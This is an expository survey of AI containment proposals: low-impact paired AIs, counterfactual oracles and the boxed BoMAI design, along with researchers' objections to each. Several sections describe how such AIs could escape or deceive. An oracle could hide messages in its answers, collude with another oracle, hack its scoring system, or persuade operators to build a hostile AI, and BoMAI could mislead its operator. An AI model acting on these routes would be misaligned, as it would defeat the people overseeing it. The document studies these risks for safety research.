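Another commenter asked why anybody should split the answer. If designers can make an AI act on a false assumption, they could have one AI assume that the laser will misfire and ask it for both coordinates. Armstrong replied that "deflect the asteroid without undue impact on the world" is hard to define, while low impact and a false belief are both easier to define, so he wanted to combine them. His reply justifies the false assumption better than it justifies the second AI. Splitting does have a practical advantage, because the assumption is then about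 a signal on a wire, which the designers control.

Splitting also works for questions that have no natural halves. For a yes-or-no question, the operators can pick a second, unimportant question that the AIs can solve and people can't, and whose answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Alice reports whether the two questions have the same answer, and Bob answers the unimportant one. Each report alone looks like a coin toss, but together they reveal the answer to the first question.

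Each AI's score assumes that the other is silent, so each expects its own half to be useless. Neither penalty therefore limits what the complete answer does, but neither AI gains anything from manipulating people through that answer. They also gain nothing from colluding, which a commenter on *Reduced impact AI* expected of AIs working on parts of one problem. Safety then depends on what the designers count as a correct answer.

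Vanessa Kosoy's point about the laser applies here too. With a formal model of the problem, an oracle that only does mathematics could calculate both coordinates, and Alice and Bob would be unnecessary. Without such a model, "correct" coordinates may have unintended effects. Alice's penalty would apply to an effect that the x-coordinate has by itself, but not to one that needs both coordinates.

### What Alice and Bob leave out

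Alice calculates its impact for a world in which the asteroid almost certainly hits the Earth. A commenter on *High impact from low impact* pointed out that the collision would wipe out the evidence of many harmful plans. For example, Alice could start a Ponzi scheme to buy more computing hardware, taking money only from people who would otherwise have saved it and who wouldn't ask for it back before the asteroid arrived. Alice would calculate that this has almost no impact. But in the real world the laser destroys the asteroid, so the investors are still there to ask for their money back.

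Armstrong himself raised a more general problem. Alice could build a device that gives the correct x-coordinate and behaves well if Bob is silent, but does something else if Bob is on. Alice's penalty for the device is low because the penalty covers only worlds where Bob is silent. But Bob is on, so the device behaves in the way the penalty doesn't cover. Alice has no motive to make that behavior either harmful or safe.

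The problem is worse if Alice and Bob are robots that move around and aim the laser themselves, because each will see the other working but have to act as if the other were off. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the robots would have to invent complicated explanations for what they saw, and that their behaviour would probably become undefined.

In another post, *The president didn't die*, Armstrong shows how strange that behaviour could be. He imagines an AI that behaves well if the US president dies on 1 April, and looks for a way to make it behave equally well if the president lives. One option is to make the AI believe that the president died, whatever it observes. It then has to believe in a conspiracy to hide the death, and it must suppose a larger conspiracy after each search that finds nothing, until it starts to doubt the laws of physics.

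Dewey suggested letting the AI learn normally and changing this one fact just before it makes a prediction. Suppose the president's death would have led to a nuclear war that destroyed Paris. The AI walks through the intact city, sees a barracks, and starts digging through imaginary rubble to find out what is left of it. It observes the city accurately but acts as if the war had happened.

### Grue and the rule with a hidden exception

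Armstrong and Levinstein propose getting around this by having each AI assume that the other is off while it forms general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world" and "don't fill the universe with self-replicating probes." Each AI would program these concepts into a robot, which could then meet the other robot and still follow them.

But other concepts fit the same assumption equally well. For example, the rule "if the other AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts" has no impact in any world that the AI's penalty covers, so it passes the test.

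The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same difficulty with the invented word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they differ about the emeralds still in the ground. The lecture notes *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* present this as refuting the idea that a generalisation always gains support from its instances. Goodman (1984) held that reasoning from past cases needs the right categories, and that with the wrong ones it is invalid even if its conclusion is true. The nuclear war rule resembles low impact in the way that grue resembles green, with the other AI's activation in place of the date.

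Armstrong explains in *Green emeralds, grue diamonds* why it wouldn't work for designers to ban any concept with an "if" in its definition. Let "bleen" be the reverse of grue, blue before the date and green after it. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would define green as "grue before the date and bleen after it", so for them green would be the concept with the "if".

Armstrong looks for the difference in the evidence instead. In our world, people can learn an object's colour in a lit basement without knowing the time, and learn the time from a clock without seeing the object. They hardly ever learn that something is "currently grue" without also learning its colour or the time. In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, he turns this into a formula. Let X mean that the other AI is on, Z be a candidate category and E be the evidence that the AI might find. The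 most natural categories are those with the smallest variance, across the possible evidence, of

log [ odds(Z | E, X) / odds(Z | E, ¬X) ],

where the odds of Z are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false.

Suppose Z is "nuclear war", and war is independent of whether the other AI is on. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 1 whatever the evidence, so the variance is zero. If Z is instead "war if the other AI is off, peace if it is on", the ratio becomes the square of the odds of peace against war, which is 9,801 when the chance of war given the evidence is 1%, and 1 when the chance is 50%. The variance is therefore large, and the category counts as unnatural under the formula.

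The result depends on the evidence in the world, which a powerful AI could change. Armstrong imagines an AI that hides every object in a box, smashes the clocks and installs detectors for "currently bleen" everywhere. His later design therefore uses a theoretical sample of evidence from the moment the AIs turn on, which they can't alter.

That design also lets the probability of any category change by at most a factor of 100 when the other AI is on. Armstrong assumes that the laser cuts the chance of a collision by only a factor of ten, so saving the Earth stays within the limit. But the same limit would let the chance of a nuclear war rise from one in a thousand to one in ten, as came up in the discussion under the post. One reply said that this might be "the fatal flaw", and Armstrong had already written that he wasn't sure the idea was sound.

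The repair suggested in the comments is to lower the limit to a factor of two and exempt the asteroid's fate, by having somebody announce a week later that it missed. Armstrong and Levinstein also mention conditioning on a successful deflection, so that the robots don't treat a correct coordinate as a forbidden impact. Either way, the two-AI scheme then depends on announced success, and the luck bound applies to it too. The asteroid would need a reasonable chance of missing the Earth even if one of the AIs had never turned on.

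## An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

In the scheme with two AIs, each one acts as if the other were off. Designers can do something similar with a single oracle by rewarding it only for answers that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this a counterfactual oracle. It has no impact penalty, and it gets a reward based on its answer's accuracy only if a random erasure event has hidden the answer from everyone.

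Armstrong and O'Rourke make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of the messages it could write would lead people to release it, and release would give it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in this position writes the message that gets it out. The operators could prevent this by always switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, but then it would have no reason to give a good answer either. The erasure event supplies that reason. (The paper also describes a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which has to choose from a short list of permitted answers.)

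### From the question to the reward

Suppose an investor asks an oracle how much profit a company will make next quarter. Call the profit F, the oracle's answer o and the erasure event E. The oracle has to write o before it can determine whether E will happen.

Most of the time E does not happen. The operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only afterwards does anyone read the answer. Once in a while E does happen. Then nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the company to announce its profit, and gives the oracle a score S(F, o) for accuracy. The reward is therefore

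R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The oracle gains nothing by writing an escape message, whether or not E happens. If E doesn't happen, people read the message, but only after the oracle has finished with a reward of zero. If E happens, only a program reads the message, and the message scores badly when the program compares it with the company's profit because it is a bad estimate. This argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the program and that it tries only to maximize its reward for the current question. Most of the later criticism concerns these two assumptions.

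E can be rare. The oracle's expected reward is the chance of E multiplied by the score it expects if E happens. Its answer doesn't affect the chance of E, so the best answer is the same whether E happens once in ten questions or once in a thousand. People usually do read the answer, but it is the one the oracle would have given if nobody were going to read it.

### Why the best answer is an honest one

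The score must be a proper scoring rule, which means the oracle gets its best expected score by stating its true expectation. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 is wrong by 2 either way and scores −4. An answer of 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, for an average of −8.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe. Take any smooth curve g that bends upwards everywhere, and let g′ be its slope. Then

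S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

is a proper scoring rule. To see why, draw the straight line that touches the curve at o. The expected score is the height of this line at the point where o would equal the expected profit. The curve lies above the line except where they touch, so the expected score is highest if the oracle's answer is the expected profit itself. With g(o) = o², the recipe gives the squared error, apart from a term F² that the oracle can't influence.

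Because the reward is zero unless E happens, the oracle's best answer is the profit it expects if E happens. Writing 𝔼 for an expected value, that answer is o = 𝔼(F | E). And because nobody reads o when E happens,

𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every possible o.

The oracle can't change the quantity its score depends on, so the design avoids self-confirming predictions, which come true partly because people read them and respond. If investors trust an oracle that predicts a fall in a share price, they sell and the price falls, but if it had predicted a rise, they would have bought and pushed the price up. An oracle rewarded for accuracy in the ordinary way could choose either prediction without anyone having specified which it should prefer.

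The operators can ask many questions at once by adding up the scores, and the answers can be any length. They can also ask for the most likely outcome and its probability. If g is increasing, the oracle's expected score rises with the probability it can honestly state, so it names the outcome to which it assigns the highest probability.

The idea also works without a reward. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a system that only predicts its next observation from its past ones. If nobody is going to read the prediction, the system first receives a special erasure message. To get a counterfactual prediction, the operators have it predict as if that message had arrived. They can also run it without the message, and the difference between the two predictions indicates how much room there is for manipulation.

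### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the oracle's prediction, the companies' profits are 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the prediction is public, investors and customers respond to it, and the company's profit becomes 70% of its unread value plus 60% of the prediction. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It took a company's name and predicted its profit, and it learned only from erased predictions.

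For the company whose profit is 6 when nobody reads the prediction, the trained oracle predicts 6. Once that prediction is public, the profit comes to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the oracle is wrong by 1.8. The self-confirming prediction is 10.5, the solution to p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × p. An oracle that learned from its public predictions would move towards 10.5 and end up exactly right.

In the experiment, the error on erased predictions fell to zero, but the error on public ones did not. A perfectly trained oracle predicts the unread profit u, but the actual profit is 1.3u when the prediction is public, so the oracle is wrong by 0.3u. For the most profitable company, it predicts 25 and the actual profit is 32.5. The average of u² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so the mean squared error on public predictions should be 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1.

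These errors are a drawback of the design, but a small one in this example. Someone who knows how the market responds can correct them by multiplying each prediction by 1.3, and picking the most profitable company requires no correction because the order stays the same. In real markets the errors are harder to deal with, because people may respond more strongly to news about one company than another, and usually nobody knows by how much.

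The honest prediction also affects the outcome, raising the company's profit by 1.8, compared with 4.5 for the self-confirming one. The design removes the oracle's reason to choose an answer for its effect on readers, but the answer still affects them. The experiment can't test whether removing that reason would restrain an intelligent oracle, since a network that turns 26 names into 26 numbers has no way to manipulate anyone.

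### Asking again, and asking another oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out asking again after an erasure, even though the operators still want an answer. If the oracle expects people to consult a second oracle whenever its own answer is erased, it predicts a world in which they have read the second answer.

In the company example, suppose the second oracle predicts 6 and people read it. The profit is 7.8, so the first oracle learns to predict 7.8. When people read that prediction, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. If people always ask again after an erasure, the predictions rise towards 10.5.

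A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the work, suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will be erased too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then base every answer on an extremely improbable world, in which its users would probably be very frustrated. For example, if one answer in a hundred is erased, five in a row are erased once in ten billion tries. He preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid asking again.

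That rule would be hard to enforce. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want all their questions answered, and so to ask the same question again in different words. Answers to different questions can also be logically connected, so an answer people read may reveal part of another they were not supposed to see.

A second organisation with its own oracle causes the same problem without anyone breaking a rule. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, but its prediction accounts for people reading the other oracle's answer.

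In the company example, let the two predictions be a and b, and suppose the market responds to either one as it did in the experiment. If the first prediction is erased, people still read the second, so the first oracle learns to predict a = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × b. The second learns to predict b = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × a. The only solution is a = b = 10.5, the self-confirming prediction the design was meant to avoid. If each prediction has its own one-in-a-hundred chance of being erased, both are occasionally erased together, but this only lowers the result to about 10.4.

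| Situation | Prediction | Profit once the prediction is public |
|---|---|---|
| One oracle, and nobody asks again | 6 | 7.8 |
| One oracle, and people ask a second one after an erasure | 7.8 | 8.88 |
| Two oracles with separate erasure events | about 10.4 | about 10.4 |
| An oracle that learns from its public predictions | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The organisations could fix this by sharing one random event that hides all their predictions at once. Both oracles would then go back to predicting 6. But every organisation that forecasts the same thing would have to take part, including competitors who may keep their oracles secret. Human forecasters and ordinary trading programs also influence prices, so it isn't obvious who counts as running an oracle.

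### Plans that nobody carries out

A forecast of a company's profit can be scored even if nobody reads it, because the company announces its profit either way. A plan to cure cancer is harder to score. If an erasure happens, nobody reads the plan or tries it, so a brilliant plan scores no better than a useless one. A machine could carry out the hidden plan instead, but then the oracle's answer would affect the world, and its reward would depend on those effects.

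The problem is smaller if the question already contains the plan. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. Because the question names the treatment, doctors can test it without seeing the oracle's answer. But they have to run the test whenever the answer is erased, or the oracle has no reason to be accurate when people will read its answer.

The same approach can help people choose from a long list. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong considers how to decide which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The operators promise that, if an erasure happens, they will fund two teams picked at random and compare their work after a year. They ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. An oracle that already understands the world could answer well, but one that has to learn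 from its scores would struggle. If erasures happen once in a hundred questions, and the operators can score the oracle only when they happen to fund the team it named, it gets about one score per fifty million questions.

The contest produced a better method for open-ended work, which is to ask the oracle what people would write if they never saw its answer. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, proposed having it predict the best posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, over some future period. If an erasure happens, researchers write their posts as usual, and a program scores the oracle by how closely its text matches the posts that readers rated highest. Otherwise, researchers can read the predicted posts now instead of spending months working out the ideas themselves. Armstrong later gave Dai the $350 prize for the best question to ask a counterfactual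 oracle.

Another entrant suggested a more general version. The operators promise that if the oracle's answer disappears, they will wait a week and then write their past selves the most useful message they can. They ask the oracle to predict this message, which might contain scientific results, the locations of disasters or winning lottery numbers.

With this method, an oracle could suggest a treatment for a disease without being rewarded for curing anyone. It would describe the treatment because it predicts that people would otherwise have discovered it. But if people would need thirty years to find a cure, the oracle has to predict thirty years ahead, and the operators have to wait thirty years to score a single erased answer. Dai noted that if predicted newspapers were used to warn of disasters, the oracle could not warn of any that would destroy the system that scores it, so a reassuring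 forecast might mean very little.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way for the oracle to go beyond what people could write unaided. If an erasure happens, a person answers the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle is scored on how closely its hidden answer matches the person's. Because the person reads the answers to those smaller questions, the oracle has a chance to influence that person. One commenter described the worst case, in which the oracle answers every question with a convincing argument for repeating that same argument. The person repeats it, so the two answers match and the oracle gets a perfect score.

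Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only if all the smaller answers are erased as well. Dai pointed out that people would then have to answer every smaller question themselves. If each question leads to ten others through five stages, the last stage alone has 100,000 questions. An accurate oracle would therefore predict that people ran out of time.

### Messages from the erased world

Predicted text can be unsafe if its predicted author is unsafe. A commenter on *Contest* asked what would happen if another AI would have written some of the forum posts to manipulate people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the same danger for models trained on human writing. Dai suggested using a private forum inside a research team instead. This would keep out an AI that posts under a false name, but not one that has taken over the world before the team writes its posts.

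The message to the past shows how such an AI could do harm before it exists. Suppose a hostile AI has a 1% chance of taking control within a month, and the oracle picks at random from the messages that might be written in a month, weighted by their probabilities. The operators then have a 1% chance of reading a message written by the hostile AI. If the message persuades them to build that AI today, they face the danger now instead of in a month.

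Dai observed that the hostile AI would need an unusual motive to send its message. It would exist in a world where the oracle's answer had disappeared, and the message would help only its counterpart in a world where people read the prediction. It would have to give up something in its own world to benefit one that, from its point of view, never happened. Only some theories of rational choice recommend such sacrifices.

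If oracles' forecasts overlap in time, the danger can spread much further back. Suppose a hostile AI will appear on Thursday. An oracle asked on Wednesday to forecast two days ahead might pass on a message that leads people to build the AI on Wednesday. The hostile AI would then fall within the range of an oracle asked on Tuesday, and so on back through the chain.

The hostile AI could also bribe the oracle. Once in control, it could make a hidden forecast come true or give the oracle the highest possible score. In return, the oracle would have to include a message in its forecast, perhaps in the last few decimal places, that leads people to build the AI sooner. This breaks the equation 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E), because the scoring system stores the answer even though no person reads it after an erasure, and an AI that takes over that system can read and act on it.

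Armstrong wrote that a chain of oracles could only bring forward a hostile AI that was coming anyway. A commenter asked whether two oracles running at the same time could cooperate to create one. Armstrong agreed that two counterfactual oracles would be enough. Each could hide in its answer the design of an AI that would reward the other. If the first answer disappears and people read the second, they build an AI that gives the first oracle a perfect score, and the reverse happens if the second answer disappears. Each oracle helps the other when it has no reward of its own to lose. They don't have to communicate, but each has to expect the other to reason in the same way.

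The repairs proposed for these problems all make the oracles less useful:

- **Waiting periods.** Nobody uses an oracle while another oracle's forecast is still running. The commenter who suggested this saw that it would require worldwide cooperation, and that people would be tempted to cheat.
- **Erasure insurance.** Operators stop using oracles only after an erasure, and only for as long as the hidden forecast runs. Because erasures are rare, a small charge on every question could compensate customers for the interruption. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI that appears during a single forecast could still send a message back to its start.
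- **Privacy limits.** Operators never read a predicted message. They ask questions about a large collection of messages, using methods developed to protect individual patients in medical databases.

The last of these limits a hostile AI's influence by an amount the operators can calculate. Suppose the oracle predicts a hundred messages, and a hostile AI wrote ten of them. The operators add random noise to their question so that changing any one message changes the probability of each possible result by at most 1%. Ten messages together can then raise the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.10. This protection is strong, but the noise also prevents the operators from copying out a single useful message. Dai pointed out that this would rule out all of his own proposals. The method could still work for a question such as whether a line of research succeeds within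 a month.

The commenter who raised the danger concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers. Dai thought this was too absolute, since using one might still be the best option in some circumstances. Insurance seems the most practical fix, because for a small charge it lets people use oracles freely as long as no erasure happens. But it relies on every operator to stop after an erasure, when their customers are still waiting for an answer.

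### Supervised learning with a random choice of lessons

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the counterfactual oracle as ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns to match correct answers that it did not help to produce. An erasure means that the operators have chosen a question for training, and nobody reads the system's answer to it. The system keeps learning while it is in use.

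Choosing at random which questions to train on improves on the usual practice of training a system first and using it afterwards. Christiano explains why in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Training data becomes less relevant as the world changes, and a system may have learned patterns that held only in that data. If any question can be chosen for training after the system has answered it, the training questions don't differ systematically from the rest, so a system that does well on them should also do well in real use.

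This guarantee holds on average and over time. As Dai says, a system may do very badly while it is still adjusting to a change, and a single bad answer might be enough for a catastrophe. He thought it was misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their designs "both safe and useful". One of the problems he thought they had left open was that an oracle that can't predict exactly what a person would write might produce the work of someone similar with different values.

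Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected to the assumption that the oracle can't reach the scoring system. A real machine calculates the score, and nothing guarantees that an intelligent oracle can't interfere with it. He argued that making the machine very hard to hack leads back to the problems of keeping an AI in a box. Dai first answered that the risk seemed much smaller if the machine only stores the oracle's answer and compares it with a correct answer produced independently. He later decided the problem was harder than he had thought, because an oracle that aims to make the two answers match might break out and change the correct one. Designers need an oracle that tries to match the correct answer but behaves as if it had no influence over it, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

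Michaël Trazzi, who took part in the same discussions, doubted that the design prevents manipulation in practice. He argued that a new oracle has to experiment while people read nearly everything it writes, so it might write an escape message by accident. Others replied that nothing pushes the oracle towards such a message and that the chance of writing one at random is negligible. This reply is convincing at least for a long, persuasive text.

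Trazzi also worried that a learning system might treat the zero reward for answers people read as information about how good those answers were. With a squared-error score, zero is the best possible score, so every answer that people read would seem perfect. The solution is to leave those answers out of training, as Armstrong and O'Rourke did in their experiment.

His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an intelligent oracle would know that very similar oracles will face similar questions after it shuts down. If it cares about their success, it still has a reason to escape. A commenter on *Oracle paper* gave the example of an oracle that answers every question with the same escape message until somebody reads it. Armstrong replied that designers choose what the oracle's reward covers and can limit it to the current question. Trazzi accepted that this would work. But the safety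 then depends on the oracle being indifferent to later questions, and switching it off does not by itself make it indifferent.

### What training leaves undecided

Designers can write a reward that covers one question, but training may produce an oracle that pursues something else. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data, in which no prediction affected an outcome. An oracle that ignores the effects of its predictions and one that exploits them would give the same answers on all this data. Their answers would differ only once people start to read and respond to them. This is much like the problem of green and grue, where two rules agree on every emerald anyone has examined.

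They call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it chooses its prediction without considering the prediction's effects. Rewarding an oracle only when its answer is erased unread does not guarantee this. They compare the oracle to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may still choose an answer to impress their friends. In the same way, an oracle could describe a world where nobody reads its answer, but choose its words for their effect on the people who do read it.

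An oracle that wanted the highest total score over its lifetime might, for example, give a few distorted answers to secure a steady supply of easier questions. Each distorted answer would lower its score if an erasure happened, but the easier questions could raise it by more.

Whether training would produce such an oracle depends on the method. A commenter on Dai's post imagined an algorithm that leaves a system unchanged after each success and scrambles it completely after each failure. Although each score covers only one question, the system that survives after a long time would be one that succeeds at every future question, and one way to do that is to make those questions easier. Dai replied that the usual method, gradient descent, makes small adjustments that improve performance on the current question, so it should remove any tendency to sacrifice that question for later ones. Hubinger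 was less confident, because a system that cares about the future may be simpler, so training may find it first.

Rubi and Johannes think an oracle is more likely to consider each question in isolation, although they know of no way to guarantee or test for this. Even this would not be enough if the oracle reasons that its choice is evidence of what similar oracles choose. It could then accept a worse score on one question as part of a policy that benefits all the oracles.

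They would prefer an oracle that doesn't know it exists, since it couldn't plan to influence anyone. Nobody knows how to build one reliably. Designers would have to find and remove everything the system knows about itself, or keep every hint of its existence out of the training data. Even then, an intelligent system might work out that it exists from ordinary facts, such as that machines can make predictions.

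## An AI whose task ends before its answer leaves the room

The counterfactual oracle gets no reward for the answers people read. Another way to remove an AI's incentive to influence its readers is to end its task before the answer can have any effect. Christiano described a scheme of this kind in 2012, in the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. The operators put an AI in a well-insulated box, give it a goal and have it write its answer in a register, a small piece of memory. After thirty minutes they shred everything in the box except the register. After an hour they take the register out and read it.

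The AI's goal and its impact penalty both cover only that hour. The answer may change the world a great deal later, but those changes don't count for or against the AI.

### What an impact penalty adds

To one commenter, none of the scheme's safety seemed to come from measuring impact. The commenter asked whether the scheme amounted to making the AI indifferent to everything after the first hour, capping the length of its answer, and destroying the rest of the machine once the hour is up. If there was more to it, the commenter wanted an example in which this much simpler version fails and Christiano's succeeds.

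This seems right for events after the hour. An AI with no interest in those events has no reason to plan for them, so a penalty on them would have nothing to discourage.

In Christiano's example, an AI whose goal is to make a reward signal as likely as possible might break out of its box during the hour and kill everyone to secure the signal in time. A penalty on changes to the outside world would discourage this. Another participant gave a milder example, in which the AI hacks into supercomputers to get more processing done before the deadline. But Christiano described the penalty as just a formal way of saying "stay in the box", so it matters only if the AI can act outside the box. He also doubted that anyone could define "the next hour" or the inside of the box for an AI.

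The scheme is also limited because any reward has to arrive within the hour, before anyone reads the answer. This works for a mathematical proof, which a program in the box can check, but not for an answer that only a person can judge, such as a research proposal, because somebody would have to read it while the AI is still running.

### A sealed room with a person inside

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, put the person who reads the AI's output in the box with it. Their design, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), is a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. They worry that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would take over the world to control its own reward.

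BoMAI works in episodes, which are separate sessions with a time limit. It is myopic, meaning that it chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode and gives no weight to later ones. (Developers of language models can make the horizon shorter still, down to a single step.)

During an episode, the computer and a human operator are in a sealed room with one door. BoMAI prints text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1, and this exchange repeats a fixed number of times. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining exchange. The next episode starts only when an operator comes in and the door locks again.

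The argument for BoMAI's safety is that it can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize. It therefore gains nothing by steering the outside world toward a particular outcome. It also has an incentive to keep the door shut, since opening it early would reduce its reward.

The scheme depends on the room's walls, and the paper includes a design for them. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between the layers. A metal cage around the outside blocks radio waves. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If air gets into either vacuum during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues consider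 the operator's job safer than coal mining or space travel. They also check whether an operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, and find that a person stops only about one every few years.

### Learning from an operator and a mentor

BoMAI learns from two people. The operator supplies observations and rewards. A second person, the mentor, shows it what to do by choosing its actions for whole episodes at a time. BoMAI asks for the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. If IG is the information it expects to gain from a mentored episode, the probability of having one is

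p = min(1, η × IG),

where η is a constant that the designers choose.

This rule makes the mentor's role shrink. A mentored episode happens with probability p and yields IG on average, so the expected information gain from each episode is at least p × IG. The rule makes IG at least p/η, so that expected gain is at least p²/η. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty and can only learn so much, so the sum of p² over all episodes must be finite. For instance, if p were 1 in the first episode, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, the squares would add up to about 1.6, and the mentor would handle about 14 of the first million episodes.

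Cohen and colleagues also show that BoMAI's reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would have earned. They expect BoMAI to do far better, because no person learns everything their observations could teach them. In their example, an operator types in enough data about cancer for BoMAI to predict the effects of treatments and propose research the mentor could never have thought of.

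No one could run BoMAI as written. It has to consider a vast range of world-models, which are programs that predict its observations and rewards, and one of them must be exactly true. In effect, it would have to simulate the whole world, along with many alternatives. The design is meant to provide something definite to prove theorems about.

### Which world-model wins

The short argument shows that influence over the outside world is useless to BoMAI. But BoMAI also has to believe this, and its experience may not give it enough evidence to tell whether it is true.

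Two world-models can predict the same rewards as long as nobody tampers with the computer's memory. In one, the reward is the number the operator types, and in the other, it is the number that ends up stored in memory. But an AI that believed the second might try to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that changes the stored number. Goodman's green and grue emeralds raise the same difficulty, since past observations fit both hypotheses.

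Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour world-models that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory during an episode starts with a probability proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Memory used between episodes doesn't lower this probability. If β is 1/2, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts out about a million times less probable. If β is 1/10, it starts out 10²⁰ times less probable.

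The true model can leave the outside world unchanged while the door is shut and update it afterwards. But the model with the tampered memory has to produce the episode's rewards before the episode ends, so it must compute in advance what the operator will do outside. The penalty applies to the memory this computation uses.

A world-model is "benign" if its rewards don't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. Under the safety theorem, the probability that BoMAI plans only with benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0. BoMAI plans with only the most probable model, so a dangerous model ranked second has no effect on what it does.

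The theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in a public leaderboard of AI systems trained on small simulated tasks, and found that the more successful systems used larger networks for larger tasks. The network for a pendulum described by 3 numbers was 8 units wide, and the network for a two-legged walker described by 24 numbers was 400 units wide. A harder version of the walker, also described by 24 numbers, used a network 1,600 units wide, so task size is not the only thing that matters. They also found no data on cases like the one the assumption concerns, where a room is compared with the same room plus its surroundings. They present the evidence only as a sign that the assumption can be tested.

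A small β also has a cost. Their upper bound on the expected sum of p² is

η × Ent / (w(mentor) × w(world)),

where Ent is BoMAI's initial uncertainty and the two w's are the probabilities it first gives to the truth about the mentor and about the world. If the true model needs a lot of memory, a harsher penalty makes w(world) tiny and the bound enormous. The setting that makes the safety result more certain may therefore leave BoMAI dependent on its mentor for much longer.

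### What other researchers objected to

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about the design, Cohen listed eight comments that had won prizes totaling $365. Several concern the competition between world-models. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, pointed out that a model might reuse its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. An accurate model of the room has to include the operator, who thinks about what will happen outside. If much of that simulation is already in memory, predicting the outside world might take very little extra memory, and the assumption behind the theorem could be false.

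The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for an objection about simulated aliens. A short program might simulate a universe whose inhabitants predict BoMAI's observations. If they had goals of their own, they could predict correctly for years and then change their predictions at a moment that suited them. An AI that considers every possible program has to consider this one too, however far-fetched it sounds. Another prizewinning comment raised the possibility that some of the simulated beings would suffer.

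The theorem also guarantees only that BoMAI's models will be benign from some episode onwards. It doesn't bound how many episodes come first, and one bad episode before then could be enough to cause serious harm. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will quickly learn that its reward stops when the door opens, and that the mentor can reinforce this lesson. BoMAI should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but it depends on BoMAI learning these things in that order, and an operator who types in large amounts of data about the world could change the order.

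### What the operator carries out of the room

The operator can leave the room with anything they remember. The AI's intended impact reaches the outside world this way, and nothing in the design inspects it first. Cohen and colleagues write that "having a human in the loop is not a safety measure". The operator is there because a program can't score some work, such as a research proposal.

That makes BoMAI more useful than a counterfactual oracle for open-ended questions, since it can earn a reward for a plan that nobody has tried. But the operator has to judge the plan before testing it, which gives BoMAI an incentive to make the plan convincing whether or not it is correct. Christiano won one of the prizes for this objection. The room removes any incentive for BoMAI to manipulate what the operator does later, but BoMAI still has a strong incentive to manipulate the score.

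Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may deceive its operator, but they don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the error and try again. If a solution proves faulty, a better-informed team enters the room to hear a new one. In the next episode, the team asks for the best argument that the new solution will fail. For cancer research, the operator could be a leading specialist who takes a proposal away, tests it, and comes back harder to fool.

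This works when a bad proposal fails visibly and on a small scale, as most bad cancer treatments would in a laboratory. It is less reassuring for questions like how to build a safe AI that doesn't need a box. If the operators mistake a faulty design for a safe one and build it, they may not be able to run another episode.

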